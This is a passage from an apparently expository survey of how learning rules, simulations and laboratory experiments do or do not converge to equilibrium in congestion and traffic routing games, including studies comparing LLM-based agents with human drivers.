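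Even with this kind of chaos, almost all starting points can lead to a regular cycle, except for a tiny chaotic minority. In simulations by Chotibut and colleagues, attracting cycles of various lengths appear and disappear as traffic grows. The instability of the equilibrium is the more robust finding, because it affects every crowd that starts near the equilibrium but not exactly on it.

### Two players with the same rule

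The two-cycle in the fourth row of the table first appeared in a two-player game in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017). The players choose between two identical roads, each with a delay equal to half its load. They use multiplicative weights with a rate of 10 and start with the same probabilities. Their shared probability then follows the same map as the crowd with a = 10, and almost all starting points lead to the two-cycle. With unequal roads and a rate of 40, their shared probability follows the same map as the crowd in the chaos example.

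These rates are very high. At a rate of 10, one extra unit of delay divides a road's odds by about 22,000. In this game a equals the learning rate, so two players who start with the same probabilities converge at any rate up to 8, where the factor is about 3,000. A large crowd becomes unstable at far lower rates because all the players' reactions add up.

The cycle also depends on the two players starting with exactly the same probabilities. Each round, the difference between their log-odds, the logarithms of x/(1 − x), grows by 10 times the difference between their probabilities. Any initial difference keeps growing until one player almost always takes the first road and the other almost always takes the second, which is a pure equilibrium. In the nonatomic game, all drivers face the same delays, so the differences between their log-odds never change and cannot end the cycle. In a game with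 1,000 players on the original two roads, a rate of 0.01 is enough to cause a two-cycle, but differences between players grow by at most half a percent per round, so the players can cycle together for a long time before they separate.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also prove that play converges in every congestion game if players multiply a route's probability by 1 − ε · delay instead of (1 − ε)^delay, which equals exp(−η · delay) with η = ln(1/(1 − ε)). This holds for any number of players, each with a different ε, provided that 1 − ε · delay is always positive. The proof uses an inequality by Baum and Eagon to show that the expected value of Rosenthal's potential falls in every round until the players reach a fixed point. If the fixed points are isolated and every route starts with positive probability, the limit is a Nash equilibrium.

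In the two-player game with ε close to 1, if both players start with the same probability x of choosing the first road, the linear rule multiplies x by about (1 − x)/2 and the second road's probability, 1 − x, by about x/2. Both products are about x(1 − x)/2, so the players reach a nearly even split in one round.

The linear rule is stable largely because of the condition on ε. For ten players on the original two roads, the largest possible delay is 10, so ε must be below 0.1. Near the even split, the linear rule behaves like the exponential one with a rate of at most 0.22. Ten players who start with the same probabilities begin to cycle under the exponential rule only when the rate reaches 0.44. In this example, the condition on ε limits the players' reactions much as dividing delays by the largest possible one does.

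### Other rules and steeper delays

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the results on multiplicative weights to a large class of rules. A follow-the-regularised-leader rule picks the probabilities that minimise the total delay so far plus a penalty, called the regulariser, which discourages extreme choices. Different regularisers give different rules, including multiplicative weights. On two roads with linear delays and any fixed rate, increasing the traffic or the scale of the delays makes the process unstable and eventually chaotic, unless the game is fully symmetric. The time average still converges to the exact equilibrium.

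Bielawski and colleagues also find games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so a test of stability near the equilibrium can't show what happens to a crowd that starts far away.

Projected gradient steps give a simpler example of the same problem, with a cycle instead of chaos. Ten units of traffic use two identical roads whose delay is the fourth power of the load, and the step size is 0.0003. If d is the first road's share of the traffic minus one half, the next value is −0.5d − 6d³, cut off at −1/2 and 1/2. Deviations shrink when |d| is below about 0.29 and grow when it is above. Traffic that starts with 7.8 units on one road therefore converges to five units on each, but if it starts with 8 units on one road, all ten units eventually switch roads together at every step. The average delay is then 10⁴ = 10,000, which is 16 times the equilibrium delay of 5⁴ = 625.

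Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that this loss occurs more generally. On symmetric networks with polynomial delays of degree p, standard discrete-time learning rules, including projected gradient descent, can end up in a state whose average cost is 2^p times the optimum. Play can also become chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke instead of converging to the unique equilibrium. The price of anarchy, the cost of the worst equilibrium relative to the optimum, grows only like p/ln p in the nonatomic game. In the fourth-power example, the equilibrium is optimal, so the whole factor of 16 comes from the drivers' failure to reach it.

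Piliouras and colleagues argue that the classical convergence theorems avoid such outcomes only by scaling the learning rate to the largest possible congestion, which makes drivers almost unresponsive. For example, suppose drivers use multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 1 on two identical roads with delay x^p. If they divide delays by the largest possible delay, each round multiplies a small deviation from equilibrium by 1 − p/2^p. The deviation halves each round for p = 1 but shrinks by only 1% for p = 10. If they divide by the equilibrium delay instead, the factor is 1 − p. They then reach equilibrium almost immediately for p = 1, but for p = 3 or more they overshoot by more each round.

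The right scale for the learning rate is therefore the slope of the delay near the equilibrium, which drivers don't see directly. Piliouras and colleagues call rates tuned to the delays that drivers experience "standard" and "responsive". Their theorem doesn't address whether people actually respond that strongly.

### Outdated delay information

Traffic can oscillate even when drivers revise their routes at different times, if they rely on the same outdated information. Fischer and Vöcking (2005), in *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information*, model this with a bulletin board that lists the delay on every link and is refreshed only periodically. Each driver is a negligible share of the traffic and reconsiders at random moments, using the delays on the board. They show that if drivers always switch to the better route, the traffic oscillates however often the board is refreshed.

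On the two identical roads, suppose each of the ten units of traffic reconsiders its route once an hour on average, and the board is refreshed every T hours. While the board shows that the first road is slower, drivers leave it and nobody joins, so its load is multiplied by e^(−T) before the next refresh. Over time, the traffic approaches a pattern in which the two roads swap loads at each refresh. More frequent refreshes make these swings smaller but never remove them, with the loads alternating between 7.3 and 2.7 for hourly refreshes and between 5.25 and 4.75 for refreshes every six minutes.

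Fischer and Vöcking prove that traffic converges if drivers switch with a probability that depends on how much time they would save, provided the refresh period isn't too long. Suppose a driver on the slower road who reconsiders switches with probability κ times the saving shown on the board. Near the even split, each refresh period of T hours multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 10κT, so the loads settle if κT is below 0.2. With κ = 0.1, the board may be up to two hours old. If delays rose twice as fast with load, the limit would be one hour. *Dynamic Selfish Routing* (Fischer 2007) gives the general condition for networks, which is that drivers must reduce their rate of switching in inverse proportion to both the steepest slope of the delay functions and the refresh period.

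Everyone who reconsiders during a refresh period reacts to the same figures, so the period works like a single round of simultaneous updating. The limit of 0.2 also applies to the size of gradient steps for ten units of traffic when players ignore their own effect on congestion.

*Information Lags Induce Cycles in Congestion Games* reaches a similar conclusion for drivers who differ in how sensitively they respond to old information. Whether a two-period cycle develops depends on the length of the lag and the population's average sensitivity, so cautious drivers can offset impulsive ones.

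Engineers can design computer networks to counter the problem. In the protocol that Xie, Qiu and colleagues present in *On Self Adaptive Routing in Dynamic Environments*, each router forwards packets to its neighbours with certain probabilities and adjusts these as its neighbours report delays. Routers wait a random time between reports so that they don't all update together. They also average each new delay measurement with earlier ones and send a small share of packets to every neighbour to keep testing all routes. Xie and colleagues prove that the probabilities converge to an approximate Wardrop equilibrium, though only in the time-average sense.

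### Seeing only the roads one has used

Drivers without a navigation app see no bulletin board and learn only about the roads they took. They must sometimes try other routes to learn about them, and each trial gives a noisy measurement because other drivers also choose at random.

Chen and Lu handle the noise in finite games by dividing time into episodes. Each player keeps the same probabilities throughout an episode, tries every route many times and averages each route's delays. At the end of the episode, the player uses these averages to update the probabilities with a mirror descent step. Chen and Lu prove that play converges quickly to an approximate equilibrium in mixed strategies. The approximation is close in many natural cases but can be poor in others.

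Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026) prove a stronger result in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* for games in which all players have the same options and delays rise strictly with load. After each round, players see the delay and the number of users only on the roads they took. The target is the only equilibrium in which all players use the same set of probabilities for choosing roads.

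The main obstacle is that small gradient steps tend to increase the differences between players. When ten players each pick one road at random, the expected value of Rosenthal's potential curves upwards if they all change their probabilities together, but downwards if they change them in opposite directions. Michou and colleagues add a penalty of (ρ/2)·Σ|x_i − m|², where x_i is player i's list of probabilities and m is the average over all players. With a large enough ρ, the penalised potential is strongly convex, with its unique minimum at the symmetric equilibrium of the original game. On the two roads with delay equal to load, any ρ above 1 is enough. If the delay is the square of the load, ten players need ρ above 83.

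Players can't see m, but they can estimate it from the traffic they meet. A player who takes a road with probability x and meets k other users there records k/x, and records zero in rounds when they don't take that road. On average, these numbers equal the sum of the other players' probabilities for that road. Each player then takes a projected gradient step on the penalised potential, with step sizes proportional to 1/t in round t. With a probability proportional to t^(−1/3), the player instead chooses a route from a fixed mix that covers every road.

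Michou and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities converge to the symmetric equilibrium with probability one, from any starting point. In round t, the expected value of the largest gain any player could make by switching is at most a constant times t^(−1/3), so halving this bound takes eight times as many rounds. The exponent comes from balancing two errors, since exploring more makes the estimates less noisy but takes play further from equilibrium.

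The constant can be very large. For the ten players on two roads, with ρ = 10, the formula in the proof guarantees an expected gain below 1 only after about 1.7 billion rounds. As with the other worst-case bounds, actual play may converge much faster. Michou and colleagues compare their guarantee with an earlier one by Panageas and co-workers, which bounds the gain averaged over all rounds but doesn't cover the final state. That bound shrinks like T^(−1/5) over T rounds.

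The symmetric equilibrium isn't the best one for the players. On the two roads, it has each player toss a coin, for an expected cost of 5.5 each, compared with 5 in a pure equilibrium. The penalty that the proof relies on also prevents players from settling on different roads.

The guarantee holds only if every player follows the method. Suppose there are two players and two roads with delay equal to load, and one player always takes the first road. The other should always take the second road, but the penalty makes this player end up on the first road with probability 1 − 1/ρ, which is half the time when ρ = 2, and the regret never vanishes. Michou and colleagues suggest that players track their regret and drop the penalty for good once the regret grows too large.

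## Computer experiments on random games and road networks

Simulations can cover cases that the proofs leave open, such as simultaneous best responses among players with dozens of options, or drivers who learn only from their own trips. Their results depend on which games the experimenters choose. Some researchers generate thousands of random games, while others study one or two road networks in detail.

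### Simultaneous moves in random potential games

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study how often simultaneous best responses reach an equilibrium in random potential games, where the potential of each state is an independent random number. Every player gains when the potential rises, so they all try to increase it.

With two players, the chance of ending in a two-cycle approaches one as the number of options grows. As in the splittable game, the simultaneous process consists of two separate sequences of alternating best responses. Every change in a sequence raises the potential, so each sequence stops at an equilibrium. If the two stop at different equilibria, one player plays their action from the first while the other plays theirs from the second, and they swap equilibria every round forever. With two identical roads, for example, the players take different roads in each equilibrium, but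 in the cycle they share a road every round, alternating between the two.

When players have many options, the sequences rarely stop at the same equilibrium because there are so many equilibria. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) gives the average number as m²/(2m − 1) when each player has m options, which is about 25 for 50 options.

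The sequences also stop quickly. After player 1 picks the best of about m options, player 2 can keep the old reply, whose payoff is the highest of about m random numbers, or switch to the best of about m new ones. The old reply is better about half the time. At the next step, the old reply's payoff is the highest of about 2m numbers, so it is better two thirds of the time, and so on. The chance that a sequence is still changing after k comparisons is about 1/(k + 1)!, which is below 1% for k = 4. With very many options, about 98% of games are therefore in a two-cycle by round five. The theorem gives a looser bound of about ten rounds for 95% of games.

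Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also simulated games in which the players' interests only partly agree. They drew payoffs from a normal distribution with a correlation λ between players, where λ = 1 gives a potential game and λ = 0 gives unrelated payoffs. They simulated 10,000 two-player games with 50 options each and 1,000 with 500 options. At least 90% of games ended in a two-cycle when λ was at least 0.9 for 50 options and at least 0.75 for 500.

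When players split their traffic, play converged most reliably with two players, and the same holds in some other games with continuous choices. In *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (2026), players compete to steer opinions in a social network. With the opinions held fixed, two players who best-respond simultaneously always converge, while three or more players need an extra condition. One-at-a-time best responses converge for any number of players.

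In random potential games, by contrast, Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues found that simultaneous best responses reached an equilibrium in nearly every game when payoffs were highly correlated. The probability of this rose towards one as the number of options grew. They simulated 1,000 games of each size, for three players with 50 and 100 options and for four players with 50. They have no proof for three or more players and didn't simulate more than four.

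A rough calculation may explain why a third player helps. Three players with 50 options each have 125,000 states. A state is an equilibrium if its potential is higher than that of the 147 states one player could move to, so about one state in 148 is an equilibrium. If each round sent play to an unrelated state, it would take about 148 rounds on average to reach an equilibrium and about 440 to return to an earlier state and start a cycle. The time to reach an equilibrium grows in proportion to the number of options m, and the time to start a cycle grows like m^1.5, so cycles become less likely to come first as m grows. The real process is less random and faster, and with λ at 0.9 or above, play consistently settled in under 100 rounds.

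Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues compared this with softmax policy gradient, a common method in reinforcement learning. Each player keeps a score for every option, chooses higher-scoring options more often, and gradually adjusts the scores in the direction that improves their own payoff. In three-player games with λ of at least 0.85, best responses converged in about a thousandth of the time. Policy gradient often took several thousand rounds. It usually ended at a slightly better equilibrium, but its average payoff along the way was well below what best responses had achieved by then.

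### Why random potentials are unlike roads

These results need not apply to traffic, even though any finite game with an exact potential can be rewritten as a congestion game. For the three-player games above, the rewriting creates one resource for each of the 125,000 states. Each option consists of the 2,500 resources whose states include that option. A resource costs nothing until all three players use it, and then it costs whatever that state costs. In any state, all three players have exactly one resource in common, so each player's cost is the same as in the original game.

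The potential of a road network is far more regular than a random potential. In the two-road game with ten players, Φ takes only six values across 1,024 states because it depends only on the loads. The game has 252 equilibria, while a random potential for ten players with two options each would have about 93 on average.

The difference matters most for simultaneous updating. In a random potential game, each player's best option is unrelated to the others', so their moves scatter them across the states. On two identical roads, everyone on the busier road wants to move to the other one, so the ten players end up in the two-cycle from any unequal split. The simulations with three or more players therefore show that simultaneous best response often reaches equilibrium in potential games as a whole, but they give little reason to expect it to do so on roads.

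### Random games without a potential

Heinrich and colleagues draw games from a much wider class, in which every player's payoff in every state is an independent random number. They have players move one at a time and ask whether a fixed order does as well as a random one.

Some of these games have no pure equilibrium. As the game grows, the share with at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, so no update order can succeed in more than about that share of large games. Researchers had already proved that when each player has two options, random order reaches an equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. Heinrich and colleagues conjecture that this also holds when players have more options, as long as there are at least three players.

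Players who update in a fixed order fail to reach an equilibrium in almost all large games. With n players, the probability of reaching one is at most 6n·√(log q)/√q, where q is the smallest number of combinations of the other players' choices that any player can face. For 30 players with two options each, q is about 540 million and the bound is 3.5%. For ten players, also with two options each, the bound is above 1 and gives no information.

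The proof relies on players making the same choice whenever they face the same situation. In a fixed order, once a player faces a situation they have met before, play repeats from that point. Each player has at least q possible situations, and as in the birthday problem, a repeat tends to occur after about √q rounds. Each new situation has only a small chance of leading to an equilibrium, so play usually starts to cycle before reaching one. In random order, facing the same situation again doesn't force play to repeat, because a different player may move next.

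The pattern also holds in simulations of small games. Heinrich and colleagues drew ten batches of 1,000 games for each size. With three or more players, the success rate quickly settled near 63% under random order but kept falling under a fixed order as they added players or options. With two players, the order does not affect the outcome, because a player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time. Random order does take about twice as many turns. The two-player success rate falls roughly as √(π/m), where m is the number of options per player, and is about 17% with 100 options each.

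Heinrich and colleagues also tested orders between the two extremes. They made a list in which each of three players appeared at least once, added extra turns at random, shuffled it and repeated it forever. Longer lists led to equilibrium more often, but the runs that reached it took more turns on average.

Karelas and colleagues study the cycles that arise when two players take turns and fail to settle. With independent payoffs, the average number of cycles, counting each equilibrium as one, grows like half the natural logarithm of the number of options, and the longest cycle grows like the square root of the number of options. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, equilibria are rare, and with ten options each, only about one game in 9,000 has one. When both players have the same payoffs, the only cycles are the equilibria.

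A routing game in which everyone faces the same delays has a potential, so players who move in a fixed order reach an equilibrium. A game drawn at random from all possible games almost never has a potential. The failure of fixed orders is therefore a concern for routing when drivers face different delays, as do the three drivers with home roads, who cycle when they take turns in order but settle when they move at random.

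### Navigation advice on two road networks

Yang and colleagues tested their navigation service on two networks. In the first, 60 users travel between three pairs of places, each with three or four possible routes, and 50 other drivers choose their own routes. Delays rise linearly with load, and a road with 60 cars takes 35% longer to travel than an empty one. The second network follows the layout of Sioux Falls, a city in South Dakota that traffic researchers often use as a test case. It has 100 users, 200 other drivers and the standard road formula, in which delay grows with the fourth power of load.

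They compared their two update schemes with simpler kinds of advice. "Shortest route" sends each user on the route that is fastest when they ask. "Random route" picks one of a user's routes with equal probability. "No updates" keeps using an equilibrium calculated at the start. The table gives the total expected travel time of all users, first in stable traffic and then after travel times rise on one road in the small network and two in Sioux Falls.

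| Advice | Small network, stable | Small network, after accident | Sioux Falls, stable | Sioux Falls, after two slowdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 2264.8 | 2508.5 | 3356.4 | 4265.2 |
| Random route | 2076.7 | 2192.2 | 3033.0 | 3718.1 |
| No updates | 2022.5 | 2104.8 | 2571.7 | 2799.7 |
| Simultaneous updates | 2022.5 | 2100.9 | 2571.7 | 2759.0 |
| Independent random updates | 2022.5 | 2100.9 | 2571.7 | 2759.2 |

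On the small network, the equilibrium advice cuts total travel time by about 11% compared with shortest-route advice. Picking routes at random achieves more than three quarters of this gain, so most of it comes from spreading users out. On Sioux Falls the gain is 23%, and random routes achieve about two fifths of it. In stable traffic on both networks, a service that calculates an equilibrium but ignores the other drivers does worse than random routes.

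The shortest-route figures are for users who all follow the same advice once. Yang and colleagues didn't let these users choose again after the resulting jam, so the comparison doesn't test whether repeated best responses would cycle.

Simultaneous and random updating reach the same total of 2022.5 on the small network, as the theory predicts. Linear delays give the game a strictly convex potential in the users' road flows, so if both processes settle, they must settle on the same flows. The matching totals confirm that both runs settled, but they can't show that one scheme is better.

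The advice took more steps to stabilise when each user updated with probability one half per step than when all users updated together, and Yang and colleagues conclude that simultaneous updating is more effective. Some slowdown is inevitable, since each user updates only half as often. *First- and Zeroth-Order Learning in Asynchronous Games* (2025) proves a similar guarantee, in which gradient steps still converge when players update at different times, but more slowly as the timing becomes more irregular. However, random updating can also tolerate larger step sizes, as the two-road game showed. Yang and colleagues report only one update probability and don't vary the step size, so their comparison may understate how well random updating can perform.

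After the accident on the small network, updating saves only 0.2% in total. Users travelling from node 1 to node 9, whom the accident affects most, save about 5%, but they move onto roads that the other two groups use, and those groups each lose about 1%.

On the Sioux Falls network, the advice under simultaneous updating stabilised after about 20 steps. Yang and colleagues present this as evidence that their method works even where their test for convex costs may fail. The costs are convex anyway, but the game may not be monotone, because its 100 users far exceed the five-player limit for fourth-power delays.

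Most of this doubt goes away because each user contributes at most one car. These roads pass the monotonicity test if no user accounts for more than four-ninths of the traffic, which holds wherever the expected load is at least 2.25 cars. With 300 drivers on the network, only nearly empty roads could fail. The simulation therefore covers an easy case and doesn't show what would happen if a few large haulage firms controlled much of the traffic.

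Convergence in a simulation on one road network supports a narrower conclusion than convergence across a random sample of games. If all 1,000 games in a random sample converge, the failure rate for games drawn in that way is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Sioux Falls was not drawn at random from a population of cities, so there is no similar calculation for road networks. Each run also tests only one step size. In the ten-player game, gradient steps of 1/6 converge but steps of 0.2 end in a two-cycle, which a simulation at the smaller size would not reveal. A single failure is enough to disprove a claim that a rule always converges.

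### Drivers who learn from their own trips

The players described so far know the delay on every route. In Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, each driver instead keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route. After a trip, the driver moves the estimate for that route towards the time just experienced by a fraction of the difference, called the learning rate. The driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimate but sometimes tries one at random.

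Slow learning alone doesn't prevent a two-cycle. Suppose ten drivers on the two identical roads start with estimates of zero for both and never experiment. If all take the first road on day one, its estimate rises and all take the second road on day two. They have the same experiences, so their estimates stay identical and they keep switching together at any learning rate. Random trials can break the pattern by giving drivers different histories.

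In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulate a network based on Braess's paradox, in which adding a road makes everyone slower. Drivers can go "up", "down" or "cross", where crossing uses the added road. Crossing is never slower than the other routes, so everyone crosses in equilibrium, with a travel time of 2. If half went up and half down, the time would be 1.5.

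In the model of Carissimo and colleagues, all drivers update after every round and never stop experimenting. They have separate learning rates for the route they took and the routes they didn't take. When drivers learn quickly from their own trips and slowly about other routes, travel times repeatedly drop suddenly from the equilibrium towards the optimum, then climb gradually back. On average, the drivers do better than at equilibrium. When they learn slowly from their own trips and quickly about other routes, they settle at the equilibrium. The cycles come from outdated estimates, much like the swings that occur when drivers see a bulletin board too late.

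The better outcome is fragile, because each driver gains by learning more slowly from their own trips and more quickly about the alternatives. If the designers of competing navigation systems chose learning rates selfishly, drivers would end up close to the equilibrium.

In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) let groups of drivers learn at different speeds. They simulate 200 Q-learners, half from each of two starting points, for 10,000 rounds, and repeat each experiment 40 times. The drivers explore less over time. The learning rates average 0.2, and one group learns up to five times as fast as the other, with rates of about 0.33 and 0.07 at the largest gap.

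On a version of the Braess network with two starting points, the total cost is 400 at equilibrium and 300 at the optimum. With equal learning rates, the total settles between these values. With unequal rates, the total is similar, but the faster learners have consistently shorter trips.

The second network is a simplified Amsterdam metro, with linear delays and an equilibrium that is also optimal. Michailidis and colleagues simulate three versions of it: before the North–South line opened in 2018, with that line, and with a possible future link between the west of the city and Amstel station. In the first two versions, total cost eventually reaches the equilibrium level even with unequal learning rates, though this can take thousands of rounds. With the North–South line, however, the gap between commuters from the east and west can differ from the gap at equilibrium. If those from the east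 learn faster, those from the west have longer trips than at equilibrium, even after learning has finished. In the third version, some unequal rates keep total cost permanently above the equilibrium level.

Each of these networks has a Rosenthal potential, so drivers would reach an equilibrium if they made best responses one at a time. The learners may fail because they stop experimenting while some of their estimates are still wrong. In the two-road game, suppose six drivers are on the first road and four on the second. If the six remember a delay of 8 on the second road, they will stay where they are, although any one of them could cut their delay from 6 to 5 by switching alone. The simulations vary how strongly drivers react, but all 200 drivers choose again in every round, so the results don't show whether taking turns would help.

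In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues use a more realistic simulator that models individual vehicles. Self-driving cars join human drivers on a small network with two routes, a shorter one without right of way and a slightly longer one with it. The equilibrium is also the optimum. Each day the self-driving cars choose routes in order of departure, and each sees the choices of those that have already left. Even so, when every car tries to minimise only its own travel time, the three learning algorithms tested fail to reach the optimum.

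Psarou and colleagues then penalise each car for the delay it causes others, which they measure by rerunning the simulation without that car. In runs without random variation in traffic, average times over the last 100 days fall from 62–66 seconds to 57–59 for self-driving cars, and from 64–70 seconds to about 51 for human drivers. The method takes a lot of computation, because ten cars with two routes have 1,024 combinations of choices, and covering them all would take over 10,000 extra runs. It also changes the cars' objective, so it doesn't show how selfish cars could reach the same state.

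*LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025) uses large language models to simulate 40 drivers who choose between two routes to work every day for 20 days. On the first day, all 40 take the route that is faster when empty. Some then switch while others keep to their usual route, and the loads soon settle where both routes take the same time. If all 40 had switched on the second day, they would have moved the jam to the other road. Keeping to the usual route has the same effect as the inertia in independent random updating, although nobody programmed a switching probability. This textbook problem may have been in the models' training data, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how human commuters would act.

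## Experiments with people and observations of real traffic

In a typical laboratory experiment on route choice, a group of people choose between the same roads dozens or hundreds of times and earn more the faster they travel. Everyone chooses at the same time in each round, so these experiments test simultaneous updating by players who can follow any rule. Average loads usually end up close to the Nash equilibrium, but people keep switching roads and the loads keep fluctuating until the experiment ends.

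### Eighteen drivers on two unequal roads

In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had 12 groups of 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. With n users, the main road took 6 + 2n units of time and the side road 12 + 3n. In each round, a participant earned 40 points minus their travel time. The participants didn't know the formulas, only that the main road was faster when both roads had the same number of users. In every pure equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and everyone's travel time is 30.

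After each round, participants in six groups saw only their own travel time, while those in the other six also saw the time on the other road. The average number of people on the side road was 5.98 when participants saw only their own time and 6.06 when they saw both. This number fluctuated until the end, with a standard deviation from round to round of 1.53 to 1.94, depending on the group. Seeing both times reduced switching only slightly, from an average of 4.8 people changing roads each round to 4.3.

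With the observed variances, the fluctuations raised the average travel time to about 30.8, less than 3% above equilibrium. But in every group, participants who switched more often tended to earn less.

Selten and colleagues also studied what made people switch roads. About 44% were "direct" responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad payoff. Another 14% were "contrary" responders, who tended to leave after a good payoff, perhaps because they expected others to crowd in. The remaining 42% fitted neither pattern clearly.

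### Comparison with the update rules

The rules from earlier sections make very different predictions for this game.

| | Average number on side road | Standard deviation | Road changes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous best responses | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Random switching, once settled | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Small steps to the symmetric mixed equilibrium | 5.7 | 2.0 | 7.8 |
| People who saw only their own time | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
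| People who saw both times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |

If everyone made simultaneous best responses, any split other than 12 and 6 would put all 18 people on the same road after one round. They would switch roads together every round from then on, with an average travel time of 54. The side road would average 9 people instead of 6, so the observed averages rule out this two-cycle, which they could not do if the two roads were identical.

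If each player independently updated with probability one half in each round, the group would settle in under ten rounds on average and nobody would move again, but real participants were still switching after 200 rounds.

If players started with identical probabilities of taking each road and adjusted them in small steps, the probabilities could settle at the symmetric mixed equilibrium while the loads kept varying by chance. This equilibrium comes closest to the observed fluctuations, but it predicts 72% more road changes than Selten and colleagues observed. They also reject it because it predicts too few users on the side road.

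A more general version gives each person their own fixed probability p_i of taking the side road and has them choose at random again each round. The variance of the number on the side road is then Σp_i(1 − p_i), and the average number of road changes per round is twice that, whatever the probabilities. The observed variances of about 3.2 and 2.8 would imply 6.4 and 5.6 changes per round, about a third more than the actual numbers. People must therefore have tended to repeat their last choice, or reacted to the same news in similar ways, or both.

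Selten and colleagues had more success with a simulation in which players learn whether to stick to one road, respond directly or respond contrarily. Its results fell within the observed range on all six statistics they compared. However, they chose its four starting values from 12,100 combinations, only one of which matched on all six, so the match is weak evidence that people learn this way.

### Two identical roads

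Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, ran eight versions of the game with 312 students at Tianjin University. In one version, 16 players who could see the past travel times on both roads chose between two identical roads, each with a travel time of 6 + 2n when n players used it. Three groups played this version for 83 to 94 rounds. An average of 8.04 players chose the first road, with a standard deviation of 1.77. The standard deviation would have been 2 if everyone had tossed a coin.

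Their switching data show why the loads never settled. The table averages the rates for the two roads.

| Loads | Share leaving the busier road | Share leaving the quieter road | Net number moving to the quieter road | Number needed for balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | 34% | 28% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 10 and 6 | 41% | 30% | 2.3 | 2 |
| 11 and 5 | 43% | 30% | 3.2 | 3 |

On average, the group corrected an imbalance almost exactly in one round, as Even-Dar and Mansour's BALANCE rule does. But over a quarter of the people on the faster road also left it, which nobody does under BALANCE. The curve Qi and colleagues fitted to the data implies that about 32% of people switch when the split is even. If they switched independently, an even split would be followed by another only about one time in five.

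If players switched independently at the fitted rates, the loads would have a standard deviation of about 1.9, close to the observed 1.77. The fluctuations therefore seem to be mainly the sum of many individual switches, with little sign of the growing overshoots that simultaneous best responses produce.

In the versions with unequal roads, Qi and colleagues found that people left the less-used road more readily, even when the difference in travel time was the same. They attribute this to road-specific habits and preferences, perhaps including an aversion to roads with more variable times. But part of the difference follows from the average loads. If 11 people use one road on average and 5 use the other, equal numbers must move each way over time, so the rate of leaving per person must be about 2.2 times as high on the second road. The observed rates at equal travel times differed by a factor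 of about 1.9. This doesn't explain why people settled on 11 and 5, but any process that kept these average loads would produce a similar pattern.

Another version had 24 players, three roads and curved delays. Average loads were again close to equilibrium, at 12.1, 7.9 and 4.1 compared with 12, 8 and 4. But the average time on the smallest road was 78 instead of 70, mostly because fluctuations in load raise the average time when delays are curved.

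### The same game with people and with AI agents

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared people with agents based on large language models. Each of two roads took 20 + 80s minutes when a share s of the group used it, so an even split took everyone 60 minutes. Twelve groups of 20 people stayed near an even split, whether they saw the previous day's travel times or a tip about the less crowded road with a warning that others might follow it.

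Groups of 50 agents, all running on the same GPT model, behaved very differently. When they knew only their own past trips, 99% of them changed roads every round and the average time was 96 minutes. In one run, the loads were 29 and 21. All 29 agents on the slower road then left it while 19 of the other 21 stayed, giving loads of 2 and 48. This is almost exactly the two-cycle that simultaneous best responses would produce. Showing the agents the previous day's times reduced the average to 71 minutes, while the tip with the warning put about 96% of them on the same road. Any agent on that road could have saved over an hour by switching alone, but few did.

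The agents shared a model and reacted alike, whereas people's reactions varied. In groups of 20 agents, giving the warning to five and yesterday's times to the rest reduced the average time from 71 to 65 minutes. The warned agents offset the others' rush to the quieter road, much as people who react against the majority might in a human group.

Ezaki and colleagues also ran 24 groups that mixed agents and people. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people averaged 44, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

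### Networks with an added road

The two-road game requires people to make different choices, but in Braess's network the added road can make the same route best for everyone. Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) tested this in the laboratory in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*. In one experiment, 18 players chose between two routes, each with one link of fixed cost 210 and one link that cost ten times the number of players on it. A free link between the routes then let players avoid both fixed costs. The congestible links never cost more than 180, so using both is best whatever the others do, and simultaneous best responses would reach equilibrium in one round. People converged to it slowly over 40 rounds, even though it raised everyone's cost from 300 to 360. *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) also reports an experiment on Braess's network in which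 fluctuations decreased after the road was added.

In *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, Gisches and Rapoport (2012) used a larger network with 180 students in ten groups of 18. Each group played 60 rounds with two free links in place, then 60 rounds without them. In half the groups, players saw everyone's route choices and payoffs after each round, while players in the other half saw only their own payoff and the number of people on their route.

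Without the free links, the equilibrium puts 3, 3, 6 and 6 people on the four routes. The average loads were 3.1, 3.1, 5.7 and 6.1 in the groups with full information, and almost the same in the other groups. The average payoff was 91 with full information and 93 without, so the groups coordinated better than if everyone had drawn routes at random from the symmetric mixed equilibrium (about 87), but not as well as at a pure equilibrium (100).

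With the free links, 6 people use one new route and 12 use the other in equilibrium, nobody uses the original four routes, and the payoff halves to 50. In the groups with full information, the number of people on the original routes fell from about 8.6 in the first round to 2.4 in the last. Over the last ten rounds, the new routes carried 5.3 and 10.5 people with full information, and 5.0 and 9.9 without it. Players without full information learned more slowly but reached a similar distribution across routes.

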